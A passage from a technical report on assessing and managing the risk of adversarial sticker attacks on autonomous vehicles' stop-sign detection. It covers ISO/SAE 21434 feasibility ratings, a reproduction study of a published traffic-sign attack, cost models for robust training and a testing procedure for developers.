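| Total | 11 | 37 | 1 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |
| Risk value | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The risk value combines impact and feasibility on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 5. For a severe impact, the example matrix gives 5 for high feasibility, 4 for medium, 3 for low and 2 for very low. If several paths lead to the same damage, the analyst can use the most feasible one.

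The first column is misleading because it counts the effort of making one sticker, while the standard rates how easy it is to carry out a successful attack. In tests on production cars, only 2 of 30 combinations of pattern, car and sign worked. An attacker who needs about 15 designs might take up to six months, which scores 17 points for time instead of 4. The total rises to 24, the feasibility rating falls to low and the risk value drops from 5 to 3.

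The choice of rating method matters even more. The standard also allows a simpler method based on how the attacker reaches the target, which rates attacks over a network high and attacks that need physical access very low. An analyst who classes a sticker as physical access would give all three paths a risk value of 2. This method suits attacks in which a hacker has to open the car to reach its electronics, but it makes little sense for an object on a public road. The points method is more suitable here, as long as the analyst counts the effort needed for an attack to succeed.

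Finally, the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. It could avoid much of the risk by keeping its cars out of areas where they depend on the camera to find stop signs, or share the financial part through insurance. If it retains the risk, it has to record its reasons.

Suppose the company reduces the risk by adding a map of stop signs, so that the car stops at a mapped sign even if the camera misses it. The points hardly reflect this improvement. Even if having to find an unmapped sign raises the attacker's opportunity score from 1 to the maximum of 10, the published pattern still totals only 10 points and its feasibility remains high. The analyst should instead split the scenario into one for mapped junctions, where the sticker alone no longer causes the damage, and one for temporary or newly installed signs, where the risk is unchanged and the company has to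 decide separately what to do about it.

Adversarial training might defeat the published pattern and force attackers to design a new one, but it has costs in accuracy and computing.

### Why published success rates don't fit the ratings

Papers on machine learning usually report how often an attack works, while the points in an ISO/SAE 21434 rating measure how much effort it takes. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), by Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows how hard it is to work out the effort from the success rate. They tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published attack that makes a classifier mistake one traffic sign for another. They didn't apply the standard's ratings, but their results are relevant to several of its factors.

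GRAPHITE starts with a pattern over the whole sign and optimises it under 100 simulated changes of viewpoint and light. Once the pattern works under at least 80% of these changes, the program removes the regions that contribute least and optimises the rest again. It repeats this until the attack fails, then keeps the last pattern that worked. The attacker has access to the classifier's parameters.

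The original paper reported an average success rate of 77.53%. Hamon and Junklewitz's version reached 75.37% with the same kinds of simulated change, but only 54.97% with different ones. In a further test, the rate fell from 70% to 23% when they changed the perspective, and to 7% when they also made other changes, including rotating the sticker slightly and brightening the image. The attack method was the same throughout, so an analyst could have learned little from the original paper's rate about how often a sticker would work on a real road.

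The 70% rate is also an average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across pairs of true and false signs, so some pairs must have been far easier to attack than others. An attacker can choose an easy pair, and the average then understates the danger. However, these tests used a classifier, not a detector like the one in the worked example.

Hamon and Junklewitz's experience is more useful for rating the time and expertise an attack requires. They had to repair technical faults in the published code and work out settings the paper omitted. They printed patterns on ordinary paper and attached them to a real stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting had little effect, but a small change in the camera's angle could decide whether the attack worked. Despite their knowledge of AI and security, they did not produce reliable physical patterns in the limited time they had. They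 concluded that this difficulty should realistically lower any threat assessment for this case, especially since random changes to a sign might have a similar effect.

That conclusion is fair for GRAPHITE in 2023, but such a rating can quickly go out of date. AI coding tools can now do much of the repair work that took the researchers so long. Hamon and Junklewitz also point out that the analysis would change substantially if an attacker broke into a manufacturer's servers and altered images across a whole fleet.

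Both researchers had contributed to *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), an earlier report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Joint Research Centre. In it, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues recommended that makers assess the security of AI components repeatedly throughout their life, because retraining and updates can change how a model behaves. They also advised makers to plan how to respond to incidents and distribute fixes, and to put automotive, machine-learning and security experts on the same team.

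Regulation 155 requires vehicle makers to keep their risk assessments up to date. For the sticker attack, a maker could decide in advance which events trigger a new assessment, such as a retrained detector, a published attack on a similar car or a leak of the model's parameters. Closed-track tests of each new software version would give an approval authority better evidence than an attack success rate from a paper.

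## Deciding how much robustness to pay for

The standards leave developers to decide how much accuracy and money to give up for robustness. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) proposes a cost model for this decision and concludes that most companies should not build robust models. For a car, finding realistic numbers to put into the model is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

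### The break-even point

The model compares the expected cost of errors from an ordinary model and a robust one. It uses five quantities:

- A, the ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered inputs;
- z, the accuracy lost by making the model robust, so that the robust model's accuracy is A − z;
- p, the share of all inputs that are attacks;
- cₙ, the cost of an ordinary error;
- cₐ, the cost of an error caused by an attack.

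Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as unaltered ones. The expected cost per input is then

ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A)cₙ + p·cₐ

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z)cₙ + p(1 − A + z)cₐ.

Subtracting one from the other, the robust model is cheaper if

p(A − z)cₐ > (1 − p)z·cₙ.

The left side is the harm from the attacks that the robust model stops, and the right side is the harm from the ordinary errors it adds. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this becomes pA − pz > z − pz, which simplifies to z < pA. If the original model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, a robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means its accuracy must be above 94.05%.

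Few robust models come that close. The average loss measured on CIFAR-10 is 7.6 points, and at that level robustness would be worthwhile only if at least about 8% of all inputs were attacks. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a two-point loss as an insurance premium, while a ten-point loss could make the model unusable. At 95% accuracy, the formula gives a break-even attack share of 2.1% for a two-point loss and 10.5% for a ten-point loss.

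### Adding the cost of training

Suppose the robust model also costs an extra D per input to train and run. It then pays if

p(A − z)cₐ > (1 − p)z·cₙ + D.

If both kinds of error cost the same amount c, this simplifies to c(pA − z) > D. When pA is larger than z, robustness is worth paying for if an error costs more than D / (pA − z). When pA is smaller, it is never worth paying for, no matter how much an error costs. The paper's corresponding equation subtracts the cost of errors under attack when it should add it, which would count the robust model's remaining errors under attack as savings. This seems to be a misprint, because the paper's final result agrees with the one here.

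D is a cost per input, so the developer must spread the cost of training over every input the model will handle. Raff and colleagues say robust training takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, far above the roughly tenfold increase for ten-step adversarial training. In the earlier example of a sign detector, adversarial training added 8,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $24,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. Waymo told International Business Times UK that it provides over half a million trips a week (*Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*). An operator of that size retraining every quarter would pay about 0.4 cents per trip. For a large fleet, the loss of accuracy therefore matters far more than the computing bill. A company that uses its model on only 5,000 inputs would pay $4.80 per input.

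Raff and colleagues also argue that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, and that making such a model even less accurate would be pointless. But their formula implies that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is most accurate, since the saving c(pA − z) grows with A. Their advice to most companies doesn't depend on this point, because it follows from p being small.

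### When attacks sometimes fail

In tests on production cars, attacks succeeded only 6.67% of the time, so the assumption that every attack fools an ordinary model is much too pessimistic for them. Let s₀ be the attack success rate on the ordinary system and s₁ the rate on the robust one. Robustness then pays if

p·cₐ(s₀ − s₁) > (1 − p)cₙ·z + D.

The original model is the special case in which s₀ = 1 and s₁ = 1 − A + z.

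Suppose z = 0.04, p = one in a million and D = 0. If robust training lowers attack success from 7% to 2%, then for every million inputs it prevents 0.05 attacked errors and adds 40,000 ordinary ones. An attacked error would have to be about 800,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify the training. If robust training instead lowers attack success from 100% to 40%, it prevents 0.6 attacked errors per million inputs, and the required ratio is about 67,000.

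The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025. If every successful attack killed one person, robustness would be worth paying for as long as the average ordinary error cost less than about $18 in the first case, or $213 in the second. The average could be that low because most ordinary errors are brief misses that the tracker bridges at no cost. If only one successful attack in a hundred killed someone, the limits would be 18 cents and $2.13.

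A car that misses a stop sign because of a sticker is in the same danger as one that misses it because of glare, so such large ratios can't come from the missed sign itself. The ratio can be large only if nearly all ordinary errors are harmless, or if attackers choose much more dangerous places. A developer who counts only errors that affect the car's driving will get a ratio much closer to 1, but also a much smaller z.

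### Attackers who respond to the defence

The share of attacked inputs isn't a fixed fact about the world, because attackers decide whether to attack. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, treat the decision as a game. With equal error costs and no extra running cost, their rule for the defender follows from the general condition above: use the robust model only if

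p > z / (z + s₀ − s₁).

The break-even share is about 17% for one published pair of CIFAR-10 models and about 10% for another set, trained by reusing gradients. In the second set, a mildly robust model is best when the share is between about 10% and 30%, and a more robust one is best only above 30%. The developer therefore has to choose a degree of robustness, and the most robust model available may not be the best choice.

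In the game, an attack is worthwhile if its success rate exceeds

(cost of an attempt + penalty for failure) / (gain from success + penalty for failure).

Suppose an attempt costs $50, failure costs another $50 and success is worth $1,000. The threshold success rate is then 100 / 1,050, or about 9.5%. If a defence lowers the success rate from 12% to 2%, a rational attacker gives up, and p falls to zero. Raff and colleagues' model leaves out this benefit because it keeps p fixed. Samsinger and colleagues expect the deterrent to be weak because failed attacks usually go unpunished, which puts the threshold close to zero. Attackers would then attack as often as they could, so p would equal the largest share of inputs they can influence. Samsinger and colleagues suggest that this share may be as low as 1%, in which case neither set of defences would be worth its cost.

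Attackers can also choose an easier attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that knocking over a stop sign takes no expertise and always makes the detector miss it, whatever the light or viewing angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a developer should want a sign classifier that resists tiny changes but does worse on ordinary signs.

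The paper also describes an attack in which the attacker looks for an unaltered input that the model already gets wrong. A robust model with lower clean accuracy offers more of these inputs. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his colleagues about how much this matters. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily attackers can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. For cars, that is a good reason to worry about printed patterns, because an attacker can choose the junction at which to use a working pattern, whereas a sign that the car happens to miss stays where it is.

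### One sticker and many cars

The quantity p measures how many inputs are attacked, not how many attackers there are. If a fleet makes half a million trips a week, or 26 million a year, one attacked trip in a million means 26 a year. A single sticker at a junction that 30 of the cars pass each day would cause more attacked trips than that in one day. An estimate of p based on a year with few attacks could therefore be too low by a factor of a hundred within weeks.

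The cars also share a model, so they tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a sign whose sticker has a 5% chance of fooling each car. If the cars fail independently, about 50 of them miss the sign. If they all respond the same way, there is a 95% chance that none misses it and a 5% chance that all do. The expected number of misses is 50 in both cases, so the break-even formula gives the same answer for each. But an operator that would have to ground its fleet if every car missed the sign should treat the two cases differently. Real cars fall between these cases because light and viewing angle vary, but in the tests on production cars, each pattern gave the same result in all three runs.

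*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which concerns automated decisions about people, recommends measuring the probability that all the models fail on the same input, as well as each model's error rate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that adding more financial software agents averages out their independent failures but doesn't reduce the risk from a shock to the model they all share.

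Waymo's cars shared a fault of this kind in 2026, though nobody attacked them. On 18 May, seven of them drove between cones into motorway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted motorway driving the next day and later recalled all 3,871 cars with the software. It began resuming motorway service on 25 June and finished updating the cars four days later. If an attack had revealed the fault, the five weeks of restricted service would have been part of cₐ. Shared software also made the repair easier, because one update corrected every car.

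### From errors per frame to errors per trip

Benchmarks measure A and z per image, but a company pays for crashes, and few missed objects lead to one. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimated the rate of severe crashes on motorways by multiplying the rate of severe misses (those that could lead to serious or fatal injuries) by the share of driving time in which a miss would be dangerous. In drone recordings of German motorways, that share was between 11.5% and 30.8% depending on speed, and 19.9% overall. At the overall share, a car could make at most one severe miss in about 200,000 hours if it is to have only one severe crash in a million hours.

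The calculation assumes that misses and dangerous situations are independent. An attacker can break that assumption by putting the sticker where a miss is most dangerous. If every miss there were dangerous, compared with 19.9% of ordinary misses, an attacked miss would be about five times as likely to be dangerous. That difference matters, but it is far smaller than the ratio of 67,000 in the illustration.

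Counting every frame as a separate miss can also distort the estimated crash rate. Oboril and colleagues tested a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings, and it made three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. They counted 17 misses and, under worst-case assumptions about speed, estimated a crash every 0.4 hours. Counting three would give a crash about every 2.4 hours. They acknowledge that one miss of 500 frames and a hundred misses of five frames each give the same error rate but very different risks, since a tracker can bridge the short gaps but not the long one.

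*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports this concern with simulations of a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) therefore proposes that a safety case include an explicit formula linking errors in single frames to the sequences of errors that cause a hazard.

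*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) found that failures of the driving policy, which determines how the car responds to a hazard, affected safety more than perception failures did. That result depends on perception failures being rare, and they would be common at a junction with a sticker that fools the perception system. The result suggests spending money on the software that responds to errors, but it doesn't justify ignoring attacks on perception.

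### Protections outside the model

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and asked what would have reduced the risk at the lowest cost.

| Case | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Attackers could slip malware past an antivirus product by adding text from its list of safe files | Robust model |
| A face-recognition company left its code and training data exposed online | Offline storage, marked data, simpler answers, and a robust model |
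| A printed patch on a hat stopped a system from recognising the wearer | Varying thresholds, cropping or a human check |
| Researchers copied a spam filter and prepared attacks on the copy | None, because other layers of the filter still worked |
| Fraudsters used generated videos to pass a tax office's face check | Fingerprints, or registration in person |
| A sound played during speech fooled a voice-recognition system | Accept only registered devices |
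| Researchers copied a translation model for one pair of languages | None, because copying the whole service would cost as much as building one |
| Google accused Bing of copying its search results | None |

They recommend a robust model in only two of the eight cases, and in both, outsiders could obtain the product or its data and study it directly. They conclude that robust models are most useful after a data theft, or when a company ships its model to users who can take it apart. These recommendations are judgements, since they didn't test the alternatives, and none of the cases involves a vehicle. Their argument is weaker for driverless taxis, which stay in the operator's hands, than for cars sold to the public, because car makers ship the model to every buyer.

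Raff and colleagues also recommend that three kinds of organisation take robustness seriously: those whose systems offer attackers a large reward, those whose models become part of other companies' products, and governments and their suppliers. A firm that sells the same perception system to several car makers belongs to the second group. They argue that other companies should also plan for robustness in the long run, because attackers will turn to adversarial examples as easier attacks stop working.

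*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly considers most such defences poor value for detecting network intrusions, where outsiders can't see the model's gradients or send it queries. That reasoning doesn't apply to a car, whose owner can query the model by holding signs up to the camera.

For altered inputs, Raff and colleagues suggest several measures that leave the model unchanged:

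- A company can restrict who receives predictions, for instance by requiring a credit card. Nobody can restrict who puts up a sign beside a road.
- It can add hand-written rules that are hard to exploit. In a car, one such rule would be to stop at every stop sign on the map, whatever the camera detects.
- It can retrain often, so that an attack soon stops working. This helps a car maker only if old patterns fail on the new model, which it would have to test.
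- It can check a random sample of predictions by hand, which puts an upper limit on p. If staff check 3,000 encounters with signs and find no attack, p is probably below 0.1% (at 95% confidence). To establish a limit of one in a million, they would need to check three million. Looking at every case where the camera and the map disagree would be a better use of their time.

For cyber defence, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also recommends combining several systems and adding tools that don't use machine learning. It warns that persistent attackers will exploit whatever compromise a defender makes between accuracy and robustness.

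### Driving compared with medical imaging

The same formula gives a clearer answer for software that reads medical scans. To change a diagnosis, an attacker would normally have to get into the hospital's systems and alter the scan undetected. Raff and colleagues point out that altering the patient's record would be much easier and have the same result. They add that current attacks on hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays.

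Ordinary errors also do serious harm in medicine. Suppose software reads 100,000 scans a year, one of which someone has altered, and robust training lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. The robust model makes about 1,000 more errors to prevent at most one. Each of those errors could be a missed tumour, so an ordinary error is about as harmful as one caused by an attack, and robust training does far more harm than it prevents. The software may also read each scan only once, whereas a driving system captures the same sign in dozens of frames and its tracker can correct many isolated errors.

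Hospitals also have a cheap alternative. Raff and colleagues propose cryptographic signatures to protect training data, and a scanner could sign each image in the same way so that any later change would be detectable. This wouldn't work for road signs, and it wouldn't stop someone who controls the scanner, such as a clinic that profits from unnecessary treatment. If insurers relied on software to approve claims, that motive could make p much larger.

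### A worked comparison for a taxi fleet

Counting failures per year avoids most of the problems with counting them per frame. Suppose a driverless-taxi operator defines a failure as running a stop sign and estimates the rates below from closed-track tests and driving records. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Protection | Attacked trips that end in failure | Ordinary failures per year | All failures per year, with 100 attacked trips |
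|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10 | 30 |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 14 | 19 |
| Map of stop signs | 2% | 4 | 6 |
| Map and adversarial training | 0.5% | 5 | 5.5 |

On its own, adversarial training prevents 11 failures a year. The map alone prevents 24, partly because it also helps when there is no attack. If the car already has the map, adding adversarial training prevents only half a failure a year. Training reduces the total number of failures if there are more than about 27 attacked trips a year without the map, or about 67 with it.

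Four training runs a year would add about $96,000 in computing costs at the earlier price. With 100 attacked trips, each failure prevented would cost $192,000. If preventing a death is worth $14.2 million, that is worth paying when more than about one failure in 74 kills someone. With 1,000 attacked trips, training would prevent 14 failures at about $7,000 each. With no attacked trips, it would cause one additional failure a year.

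The operator can't know which of these years is coming, and one sticker at a busy junction could turn the last kind into the first. It could deploy the robust model now and accept more ordinary failures in exchange for protection against attacks, or it could train and test the model but deploy it only if attacks begin. Keeping the model in reserve avoids the loss of accuracy in quiet years, but it protects nobody until the operator notices an attack.

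### A procedure for developers

The following steps apply the cost model to a real system. They assume that the developer can test complete vehicles.

1. Write the threat model. State who might attack, what they want, what they can change and which failure counts, such as crossing the stop line. A threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 can supply much of this. Include crude attacks, such as tape on a sign or a missing sign, as well as optimised patterns.

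2. Assume that the attacker has a capable surrogate. Test with the model's own parameters, then with several surrogates, both defended and undefended. The difference shows how much secrecy helps at present, but the safety case should not depend on it.

3. Measure the baseline before hardening anything. Record ordinary failures per trip and attack success on the existing system, since the formula needs both. Train the ordinary and robust models on the same data with the same recipe, so that z reflects only the robust training. Break the errors down by distance.

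4. Test the whole system with adaptive attacks. Give the attack team the code for every defence, along with the car's speed and braking distance. Measure how long the gaps in detection last and whether the car stops, and repeat each test often enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 7%. That takes several hundred runs per version, so most of them will have to be in a simulator that the team has checked against the track.

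5. Compare cheaper protections. Try a map check, emergency braking with its own sensor or a lower speed where the car depends on one camera. Then measure what robust training adds to the best of these, instead of what it achieves alone.

6. Set the training budget. Train versions with different degrees of robustness and calculate the total failures for a low, a middle and a high value of p. Stop adding robustness when the next version would cause more failures than it prevents even at the high value. Run the strongest available attack on the exact model that will go into the car.

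7. Monitor and repeat. AI Village, a group that works on the security of AI, recommends two measures for models that face attackers: how long it takes someone to get past the model, and how long the developer takes to respond. If attackers need six weeks to find a working pattern and the developer needs eight to release a fix, the cars are exposed for at least two weeks in each cycle. Repeat the tests after every retraining, and revise p whenever someone publishes an attack on a similar car.
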